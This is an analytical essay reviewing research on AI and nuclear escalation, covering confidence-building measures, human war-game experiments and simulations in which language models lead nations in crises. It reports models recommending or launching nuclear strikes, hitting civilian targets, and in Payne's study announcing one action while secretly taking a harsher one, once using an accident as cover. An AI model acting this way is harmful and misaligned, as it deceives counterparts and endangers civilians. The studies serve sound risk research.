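### Agreements to share information

Training operators would help with a state's own software, but for misunderstandings between states, Horowitz recommends confidence-building measures, which are looser than arms control. They include sharing information, admitting observers, agreeing on rules for military operations, and limiting how ready forces are to fight. Another is a promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Shanahan notes that such commitments are non-binding. An American declaration on military AI, which sixty countries have endorsed, had a similar promise in an early draft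 but not in the final text.

Horowitz also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement required the two navies to give notice of certain actions and share information, and Horowitz credits it with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. Suppose an American sea drone rams a Chinese patrol boat because of a software fault. Unlike a broken rudder, the fault leaves no visible evidence that the collision was an accident. Under the proposed agreement, each side would tell the other about its autonomous systems in peacetime and have a forum for explaining accidents.

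A state that rammed the boat on purpose would also say it was an accident, which is the same problem Fearon found with threats. Altmann and Sauer, who want a ban on autonomous weapons, propose a device that might also help here. Each weapon would securely record the data passing between it and its operators, and a state under suspicion would give the encrypted record to an international body. They argue that inspecting the software itself would not work because a government could change it back minutes after the inspectors left.

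Governments may still refuse to share information that makes a rival's AI safer, since it could also make that AI more effective. Horowitz expects the states with the least secure nuclear forces to take the biggest risks, and these states would have the least reason to sign an agreement. Even willing governments may interpret their promises differently. Lonergan observes that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means.

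### False certainty

Calibration may not help if the problem is how software presents its answers. Planners have usually separated forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, from foresight, which explores possible futures without predicting any of them. Generative AI can mix the two by writing a detailed story about how a rival will attack, adding maps and animations, and attaching a probability. The theory of "synthetic foresight" holds that leaders under pressure will treat such stories as predictions.

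The theory describes three ways this could lead to war. First, staffs that repeatedly see nuclear exchanges in simulations may come to regard them as normal and build them into their plans. Human analysts have tended to avoid predicting unlikely disasters because such predictions are usually wrong and make them look foolish, but a program can generate a thousand without harming anyone's career. Second, software may give an ambiguous action a definite label. When Iran fired at an American base in Qatar in 2025, it took care to avoid casualties, and analysts recognised the restraint. A program might have classified the attack simply as aggression. Third, each side may react to its own simulations, and the other may read that reaction as proof of hostile intent.

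A fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2028 illustrates the third danger. An American program estimates an 82% probability that China will fire missiles at Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. American forces disperse their aircraft and raise their alert level. A Chinese program then estimates a 91% chance of an American strike, and China mobilises its missile brigades. The American program processes the mobilisation as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95%.

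The last step, from 82% to 95%, is a mistake under Bayes' rule. It raises the odds that China was planning an attack from about 4.6:1 to 19:1, which would be justified only if China were about four times as likely to mobilise when planning an attack as when not. But China would probably have mobilised anyway in response to the American alert. If mobilisation was equally likely in both cases, it is no evidence of a planned attack, and the estimate should have stayed at 82%. Any system or person that ignores the effect of its own side's actions will make this error.

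The Taiwan story can't show that real software or generals would behave this way. It and a similar story about India and Pakistan are fictional, written with help from ChatGPT and other language models, and their commanders overrule every doubter because the plot requires it. The claim about Iran's attack is also a guess, since a model trained on accounts of earlier acts of deliberate restraint might recognise this one. The theory has some indirect support from Tetlock's experts, who gave inflated probabilities after imagining futures in detail. Language models could also plausibly be biased towards war, because people write more about wars than about crises that did not lead to war.

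The political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler expect AI to be more helpful. They argue that its "detached and unemotional analysis" could help leaders in a nuclear crisis understand how the situation looks to the other side, and so find ways to hold back. For example, a frightened president might never ask why China has moved its missiles, but an adviser could have a program write the strongest innocent explanation and list the signs that would distinguish it from preparations for an attack. Fear of being attacked drives Schelling's spiral of mutual alarm, so a tool that made the innocent explanation easier to believe could be valuable, though it would be dangerous if the other side really was preparing to attack.

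Whether AI has the effect Holmes and Wheeler hope for may depend mostly on what people ask it to do. A program that shows one future with a probability encourages users to agree with it, while one that has to give three explanations and the evidence against each works more like a good analyst. But a leader has to know that AI was involved before asking for alternatives. Shanahan's larger worry is that software far from the nuclear forces will shape an intelligence summary without the knowledge of the president who reads it. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many others feed information into them. Shanahan wants staffs to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

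In the bargaining model, uncertainty is most dangerous when governments mistake it for certainty, because two governments fight when they are confident in different estimates. The fog of war that Geist describes would do less harm in this model if both sides admitted how little they knew.

### Telling the theories apart

Each of these theories could be right about different weapons, so it is easy to find one that fits an incident after it happens. But each predicts something that the others do not.

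If the flash-war theory is right, machines will sometimes escalate a fight even when the people in charge are experienced, well informed and sensibly sceptical of software. In the other theories, escalation depends on what people believe, so such people should usually be able to prevent it. The clearest evidence for the flash-war theory would be records from both sides showing that they exchanged fire several times before anyone gave an order.

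Geist's theory implies that as AI improves on both sides, attackers will find a smaller share of the weapons they look for, and leaders will be less willing to consider a first strike. Horowitz also doubts that anyone will soon track every submarine, but his reasons include weak batteries and slow communications, which engineers may improve. If sensors got much better over a series of exercises and searchers still found a shrinking share of the launchers, that would support Geist's theory.

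Horowitz's account implies that mistakes from too much trust would be most common soon after a system enters service and become rarer as people gain experience with the same version. It also implies that states with vulnerable nuclear forces would automate before states with secure ones. Experience would not make flash wars rarer, because they escalate too fast for operators to use what they have learned. The problems caused by synthetic foresight would probably get worse over time, as staffs wrote the simulated futures into their routine plans.

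Synthetic foresight is the easiest of these ideas to test. Researchers could give two staffs the same reports about a rival, and give one of them AI-generated scenarios and probabilities as well. If the idea is right, the staff with the scenarios should be more likely to expect an attack and to want to act first, even with plenty of time and a program that has a good record. Holmes and Wheeler would expect the opposite result if the scenarios also showed the crisis from the rival's side.

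## War games and experiments with human players

Theories about AI and escalation depend on guesses about people, such as whether a frightened leader would strike first or wait. Researchers can test some of these guesses with war games, in which players take the roles of officials, read about a crisis and decide what to do. Organisers use some games to teach and others to answer a question, according to War on the Rocks. They may run the second kind once to explore a new problem, or many times with the same scenario so that researchers can compare the results. The most informative games are also experiments, in which the organisers randomly assign different facts to teams and see whether they decide differently.

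### Hacking a rival's nuclear command

One of the largest of these experiments, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), is about hacking rather than AI. It had 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Thailand and Norway. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took over the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

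Some teams learned that they had an "exploit", a way to break into the neighbour's nuclear command network and prevent a launch. Some learned that the neighbour had an exploit against them. The remaining teams were in both situations or neither. The briefing described the two exploits in almost the same words. Each would probably work, but nobody knew for how long.

| What the team was told | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear weapons used, second scenario |
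|---|---|---|
| It has an exploit | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides have one | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour has one | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side has one | 28% | 0% |

Only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used them, and the probability that all nine would have an exploit by chance is about one in 700. The other differences in the table are less certain. The gap between 21% and 11% is only about three teams, and the difference in alerts could easily be due to chance.

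Among players who had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. This contradicts the common fear that a government worried about losing control of its weapons will use them while it can. Some of this restraint came from doubt that the weapons would work at all. One player wrote of "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". Such doubt prevents a first strike, but a neighbour who noticed it might decide that it was safe to attack.

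More dangerously, many of the vulnerable teams also planned to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate for a successful cyberattack on the command network, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded. Such plans protect the ability to retaliate, but they make it easier for a mistake to start a nuclear war. The evidence for these plans is mostly quotations from what the teams wrote, so it is weaker than the counts of launches.

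Teams that had an exploit were eager to use it. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of teams that had an exploit but were also vulnerable themselves. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Forty-three teams planned attacks on the neighbour's nuclear weapons, and 39 of those plans included the cyberattack, often together with air strikes or special forces. Schneider and her colleagues conclude that overconfidence is a greater danger than fear. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider adds that players "wished away the uncertainty" because they had no good way out of the crisis, and that those who knew little about nuclear strategy used the exploit more.

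Overconfidence is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The organisers had told these teams that the exploit would probably work, so using it was not necessarily a misjudgment. An exploit also gives a team a real advantage over an equal opponent, which could encourage it to attack even if it judged the odds correctly. The teams that invented an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence, because nothing in their briefing supported it. To separate confidence from advantage, the organisers could have given every team the same exploit and varied only the stated certainty of its effects.

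The organisers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful, reasoning that if it had no effect, a weaker one probably wouldn't either. That choice makes the large effects they found harder to apply to real crises. They note that such an exploit is unlikely unless a country's command network is highly centralised, with few backups. Schneider (2026) has since argued that centralised networks create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. The teams also had no live opponent, so a cabinet that automated its missiles never had to deal with a false alarm.

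### When a rival's AI is unknown

A much smaller game varied only what players knew about a rival's AI, which makes it the most direct test of whether ignorance about AI causes escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green, a nuclear power whose ally had a dispute at sea with Purple, another nuclear power. Purple followed a script that became more violent in each of three rounds, from a crisis to limited strikes on the ally and then to large conventional attacks on both Green and its ally. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

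In the first round, the groups did not differ significantly in how harshly they responded. Players who knew little about Purple's AI used diplomacy more, partly to learn about it. They also wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors, although some worried that Purple would see this as preparation for an attack. They made fewer of the mildest moves, 4 compared with 10 in the other group, and more moderate moves, which CSIS interprets as probing.

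The difference grew once open fighting began. In the third round, players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose significantly harder conventional strikes. They argued that a strong blow would end the fighting sooner and make up for the intelligence they lacked. The informed group chose more limited strikes, hoping to leave room for Purple's leaders and software to de-escalate. The groups did not differ significantly in how much nuclear risk they saw in their own choices.

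This suggests that uncertainty about AI may do little harm while governments can still investigate it, and more once they are fighting. But with about 15 people in each group, the game could reliably detect only very large differences, of around one standard deviation, so finding no difference in the first round is weak evidence that there was none. The harder strikes in the third round could also be due to chance. CSIS compared the groups on at least six measures, and with six independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will look significant even if the groups don't really differ. The players also talked to others in their group before choosing, so one persuasive person could have swayed the whole group.

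The game can't support CSIS's conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own", because every player faced a rival with AI. Measuring the effect of AI itself would have required a third group facing a rival without it, and CSIS recommends adding one.

### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

Removing the crew from a weapon changes what a government loses when an enemy destroys it. *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, tested how this affects retaliation. Teams of national security professionals played through a crisis in which an adversary shot down one of their aircraft, which had a crew for some teams and was a drone for others. Teams that lost a drone had no deaths to avenge and could treat the loss as damage to equipment, so they retaliated less forcefully.

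A real case fits this result. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board, and then called off a retaliatory strike.

The main limitation is that the games began with an aircraft being shot down, so they show that drones can make each incident less dangerous, but not how many incidents there will be. Governments may send drones where they would not risk a pilot, and adversaries may be quicker to shoot at them. For example, a country that loses one crewed aircraft a year and retaliates one time in ten will retaliate about once every ten years. If it switches to drones, loses ten a year and retaliates one time in fifty, it will retaliate about once every five years, even though each loss is five times less likely to cause a retaliation.

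*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game in which a small group of experts played out a future confrontation in East Asia between China and a US-Japanese side. Both sides had many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much freedom their systems had in order to signal resolve, much as a government might raise its alert level. They apparently found this signal useful, but a rival can't easily see a software setting and might misread it.

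RAND's exploratory game produced no measurements and had no comparison group. Its designers also had to decide how the autonomous systems would behave. If they assumed that the machines would react quickly and forcefully, the escalation partly reflects that assumption. Combat games have the same problem. For another RAND project, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to represent AI-equipped vehicles, so the vehicles' performance depended partly on the numbers the researchers chose.

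### An AI defence system that misfires

Researchers at Stanford University wrote an AI accident into a war game about Taiwan. Its sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024 (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024, *AI GONE AWRY Game*). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 national security experts played it in 48 teams. They played advisers to the American president during a standoff, set in 2026, between a US aircraft carrier group and a crowd of small Chinese militia boats. The carrier group had a new AI system that could coordinate the defences of all its ships. The system could choose and fire at targets itself or leave the decision to fire to a person.

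The organisers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70–85% of tests, and told others 95–99%. They also varied how well the crew had trained with it. Each team recommended rules for using the system. The president then used the system regardless of the team's advice, and a destroyer fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The teams next had to respond to China, which either called for calm or moved to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan.

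Neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training had a significant effect on what the players recommended, but China's behaviour affected their response to the accident. Players' own inclinations seem to have mattered too. Of the teams that had chosen an aggressive option before the accident, 94% chose one after it, as did 65% of the teams that had first chosen a de-escalatory option. But these figures overstate how warlike the players were, because the options the researchers counted as aggressive included a naval show of deterrence and even having a human gunner choose targets.

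It is surprising that accuracy made no detectable difference, because a system that is wrong 30% of the time is far more dangerous than one that is wrong 1% of the time. There may have been too few teams to detect an effect. With 24 teams on each side of the comparison, the game could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 40 percentage points or more in the share choosing an option, such as 30% versus 70%. Players may also have ignored the accuracy figure because they did not trust tests done in calmer conditions.

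The players would have had some reason to think that even the better system was too risky. The script mentions hundreds of incidents over three days. If the system had to judge 200 of them and had a 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 95% accuracy, the expected number of mistakes would be ten. Not every mistake leads to shooting, but even a system that scores very well in tests is likely to cause an accident when a crisis produces many encounters.

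The journalist Joshua Keating played a later version from the Chinese side in the autumn of 2025. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) reports that every group in that session required a person to approve each shot and kept this rule as the crisis worsened. This suggests that experienced people are reluctant to let software fire on its own, even after being reassured about its reliability. The AI system fired on an American ship despite the rule, but the organisers had scripted the accident, so it does not show that human approval fails to prevent accidents.

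In the American version of the game, players decide what to do after their own side's AI has killed foreigners. The game leaves out the government whose citizens died, but whether a war follows may depend more on that government's reaction, and on whether it believes the shooting was a software error. An experiment could describe the same attack to teams playing that government, telling some that a captain ordered it, some that software malfunctioned, and others that the attacker blames software but has shown no proof. Comparing the last two groups would show how much their response depends on being able to verify the explanation.

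### How people treat advice from machines

Most military AI advises people instead of firing weapons, and its advice can slow their decisions. In a Taiwan crisis game that the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, hosted in 2024, players in the roles of national leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendations. A leader who receives an unexplained recommendation to disperse bombers also has to work out why the system made it. Writers on AI and crises usually expect the opposite effect, that AI will speed decisions up.

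The delay is useful if it gives staff time to find an error, but dangerous if an enemy attacks in the meantime. An extra hour of questions does little harm in a naval blockade that lasts for weeks, but with missiles in the air, leaders would have to skip the questions. The Carnegie game was a single exploratory exercise without a comparison group, so it can't show how much of the delay came from AI, since leaders also question advice from people.

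An opponent may respond differently to a government that lets AI make decisions. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan Strait game at George Mason University with two versions of the US National Security Council, one led by people and one by AI. The players acting as China were more willing to move aggressively against the AI-led council, apparently because it seemed keen to avoid confrontation. The human-led council gave up on defending two small Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast, but it escorted ships through a blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war.

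If real governments reacted this way, a cautious machine could make a crisis worse by inviting pressure. The game can't establish that, because the two councils differed in what they did as well as in who led them. Also, Americans played China, and the institute warns that they may have acted as Americans would. A better test would present every opponent with the same decisions and tell only some opponents that a machine had made them.

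Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied trust in AI with many more people but a much simpler task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

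People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge came closer to relying on it appropriately. A short military training course could therefore turn sceptics into people who trust software too readily. The pattern is also relevant to Horowitz's theory that trust goes through stages as a technology matures, but the survey compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. People who know more about AI may also differ in other ways, such as education, that affect how they use advice.

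The participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, with no lives at stake. Officers' training in recognizing hostile aircraft could help them catch the software's mistakes, but they also face more pressure, and an officer with ten seconds to decide may have no time to check the software's answer.

### Caution, pre-emption and delegation

Players were most cautious when they doubted their own weapons or had time to question a recommendation. The vulnerable cabinets in the cyber game held back from using nuclear weapons, and the leaders in Carnegie's game stopped to ask for the reasons behind a recommendation. These results fit Bas and Schub's historical finding that uncertainty about who would win a war tends to make conflict less common.

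Players mostly attacked nuclear forces when they thought they had an advantage. This fits the bargaining model, in which two governments may fight if both are confident, even though they would settle if both had doubts. The games do not show that two real governments would act this way, since the teams in the cyber game never played against each other.

In CSIS's game, not knowing about a rival's AI seems to have led players to investigate first and then to strike harder. The change makes sense if players strike partly to compensate for what they don't know. The uninformed players preferred to attack weapons because they could not tell which parts of Purple's decision-making were worth attacking. The informed players considered disrupting Purple's decision systems to slow the crisis down. This is dangerous because a rival whose systems fail may think a nuclear attack has begun.

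Players' willingness to delegate control depended on what they feared losing. In Keating's session, where a ship might have been damaged without automation, all the groups kept a person in control of its defences. In the cyber game, vulnerable teams feared losing their whole ability to retaliate, and many gave up some central control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz similarly predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states with less confidence in their second-strike forces will take more risks with automation.

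The cyber game avoids the risk of circular reasoning in the historical examples, because the organisers assigned the vulnerability at random. But to measure the strength of the effect, the organisers would need to count how many teams in each group automated their forces. The teams also didn't have to build the system before using it, whereas a real general staff would, and its officers might object.

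In Lin-Greenberg's study, by contrast, players who lost a drone knew exactly what had happened, and they showed restraint because nobody had died. That restraint might disappear if an autonomous drone strayed over a border and killed someone, because the other side would face a death and could not be sure what was intended.

### What war games can show

In the cyber game's second scenario, 9% of the teams used nuclear weapons. The chance of nuclear war in a similar real crisis could be different, because the players risked nothing, slept normally and knew that the game would end in an afternoon. Even if 9% were exactly right, calculating the annual risk would require an estimate of how often such crises happen, which the game doesn't measure. If estimates range from once in 20 years to once in 1,000 years, the annual risk ranges from about 0.45% to 0.009%, a fifty-fold difference.

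Nobody knows which way the artificial setting biases the results. Players may be bolder than real leaders because nobody will die, or more careful because they want to look responsible in front of colleagues. In the cyber game, 71% of the players were American, and Americans may see a crisis differently from an adversary's officials. Repeating a game with more people makes its averages more precise but does not remove any of these biases.

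Comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. If the artificial setting makes every team bolder by about the same amount, the difference between teams with and without an exploit changes little. Games can also reveal why teams acted as they did. The written plans show that some teams held back because they thought their weapons might fail, which a count of launches would have missed. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues for this kind of behavioural evidence and urges governments to fund more experimental games on AI and nuclear risk before a real crisis.

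War games have sometimes given planners warning of what later happened. In 1964 American officials played the Sigma games, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up and the war kept growing. The warning was early and specific, but like Bloch's warning about trenches, it did not change the plan. The United States began its sustained bombing campaign the next year, and much the same happened.

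Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said that officers at the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. His claim is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody can prepare for that many versions of a war. The exception is more interesting, because kamikaze attacks used ordinary aircraft in a way the players had failed to imagine.

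The games about AI and hacking have surprised their organisers mainly through the players' behaviour. Schneider and her colleagues had not expected players to trust their own exploit so readily while playing down their rival's. The designers wrote the machines' failures, so no machine could fail in a way that nobody had thought of. The Stanford game contains a clear written warning that a defensive AI system might kill people during a standoff with China, but its designers included that danger from the start, so the players did not discover it.

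In the closest real incident so far, the AI error was in intelligence rather than in an automatic weapon. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, mentions the Stanford games alongside a report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. A planner who had learned from the game only that automatic guns need supervision would not have been looking for errors in intelligence reports. Even one who had drawn the more general lesson, that an AI error about a Chinese vessel could start a crisis, would still have needed to work out where such errors could enter. Organisers could borrow the idea of hidden faults from the proposed test of premortems and put an error in the reports that players receive, so that players have to notice it before deciding how to respond.

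## Simulations in which language models make the decisions

War games with human players are slow to organise and expensive to repeat, so researchers have also run simulated crises in which large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, take every role. A model can play the same crisis hundreds of times. The results matter in practice because armed forces already use such models in planning, and staff who consult one in a crisis need to know what it tends to recommend.

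### The first studies

Researchers usually give a model a written role, such as the leader of a country, along with that country's history and aims. The model chooses from a fixed list of actions that runs from peace talks to nuclear attack. A program works out the consequences and adds them to the next prompt, and the model chooses again. This repeats for several turns. The researchers give each action a severity score and compare the scores across models or versions of the prompt.

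Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, used this method with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. As Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, eight copies of one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, starting from a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. They could choose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. In ten runs of each version of the simulation, all five models escalated at first, in ways that were hard to predict, and nuclear attacks were rare. An unfinished version of GPT-4 escalated most, and was the only model whose developer had not trained it on people's ratings of its answers.

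Lamparth and colleagues had language models of the same period play their Taiwan game and compared the models' choices with those of the human experts. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their answers. The models were also bad at imitating particular people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to stand in for a foreign cabinet.

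Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the early results are mainly of historical interest.

### Changing the instructions

Elbaum and Panter tested whether a user with no technical skill could make a model less warlike. They reran the calm-world version of the game with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate easily because it had little safety training. They varied the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how often it picks words other than the most likely one, and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

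| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to think about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The drop in the average is large, but the evidence about nuclear weapons is limited. Without any change, the eight countries took a total of about six nuclear actions in ten runs, and with the de-escalation instruction they took none. A model with a 25% chance of using nuclear weapons in each run would still have about a 6% chance of not using them in any of ten runs.

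If a few dozen words can more than halve escalation, a few dozen others could presumably increase it, and an officer in a hurry might type them without realising their effect. Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time, which is safer only if that answer is a good one. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims.

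In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) varied the facts of the crisis instead. He asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether it would order a military intervention, on a scale from 0 to 100. He wrote 640 versions of five crises, each with a different combination of circumstances and expected consequences, and ran each version 100 times. The average answer was 35. Strong public support at home raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points, and deaths among the other country's civilians had the smallest effect.

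In real use, the chance of victory would be somebody's estimate. A staff that overrates its own forces would put that error into the prompt, get a more warlike answer, and might take it as independent support. In the bargaining model, this kind of confidence leads to war. The choice of language model mattered even more than the facts. On the same questions, the average was 2 for GPT-4o, the larger version of Chupilkin's main model, and 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

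Models also differ in how often they attack civilian targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 simulated conflicts, set in three regions, in which three models acted for countries. All three sometimes attacked civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. A score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a shorter test would have understated the danger to civilians. The study used public models that no military had adapted, and Drinkall presents it as a proof of concept.

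### Nuclear crises between models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most widely reported study of this kind. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Then each announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities.

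At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and 95% of games reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. That count includes every action scored at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of those actions are only threats of a larger attack, so the share of games in which a side detonated a weapon may be somewhat lower. Nuclear moves made the other side back down only 25% of the time. No model made a concession, even a symbolic one, in roughly 650 choices.

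The game's rules help explain this. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so conceding was nearly always a losing move and a one-sided nuclear attack could win the game. A real president would not think of destroying another country's cities as gaining territory.

Deadlines made GPT-5.2 escalate much further. Without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. Its reasoning near the end of one game was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The average severity of its actions rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one, while the averages for Claude and Gemini hardly changed.

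Payne admits that the deadlines came with different stories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Two of the four stories with a deadline also described an enemy about to launch a nuclear attack or overthrow the government. The other two, about mineral deposits and a disputed territory, did not threaten the country's survival in that way, and GPT-5.2 still passed the threshold in both. An effect of time pressure is therefore plausible, but confirming it would require running the same crisis with and without a deadline.

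The opponents were badly surprised. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, and forecast an all-out conventional attack, but faced a nuclear one. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but at the lower nuclear levels it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. A government that judged a rival's software by its conduct in minor disputes could similarly misjudge how it would act in a major one.

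Payne also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended. In one case Claude judged that its own accident gave it cover for a deliberate nuclear move, and real governments could reason the same way.

The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this part of the design because the accidents could only make things worse. Three games ended in full-scale nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme and an accident escalated it. In the third, Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war deliberately, in a scenario where the enemy was about to strike first. Payne reports the role of accidents in the paper, but the headlines left it out.

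### The same question asked again

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a very large number of single questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 situations. About half were crises in which a state could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that stressed the danger. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

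In the simulated crises, models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models threatened to use them much more often. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The models often answered the same crisis prompt differently from one run to the next. All five answers to a prompt were the same only 43% of the time. For 24% of crisis prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42%. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but the models showed little preference for any position in the list, so the order probably explains only a small part of this variation. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

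The country in the prompt mattered more than the added warnings about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. In otherwise identical situations, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines. The warnings raised the rate of nuclear choices significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

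*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports much larger effects. Nine models advised a nuclear power on the last move of a game against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. When the model's side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. Touchent then kept the scenario the same but added an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English, and the launch rate rose to 93%. When the instruction was to write the analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

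Using a language model as referee as well adds more instability. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had AI referees rule twice on the same 378 moves with the same dice rolls. The second ruling changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when the referee could only adjust a number from a rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the number freely. Rivera and colleagues also used a language model to write up each day's events, so some of the unpredictability they found could have come from that model.

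GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its record shows how much the set-up matters.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Rival superpower, no deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne | Rival superpower, with a deadline | Reached it in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single crisis questions with five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
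| Touchent | Last move, enemy unable to retaliate | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because a game contains many choices and a question contains only one. Even so, no one could have predicted the rates in the other rows from any single row.

The differences between the simulations in the table also make it hard to say whether newer models escalate more or less than older ones. Nuclear attacks were rare in the 2024 simulations and common in Payne's, but Payne's games began with two nuclear superpowers already in a crisis and rewarded escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 more recent models that found similar risks to the first study. Better reasoning did not remove those risks. Measuring a trend would require running old and new models through the same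 game.

### Uncertainty about one's own system

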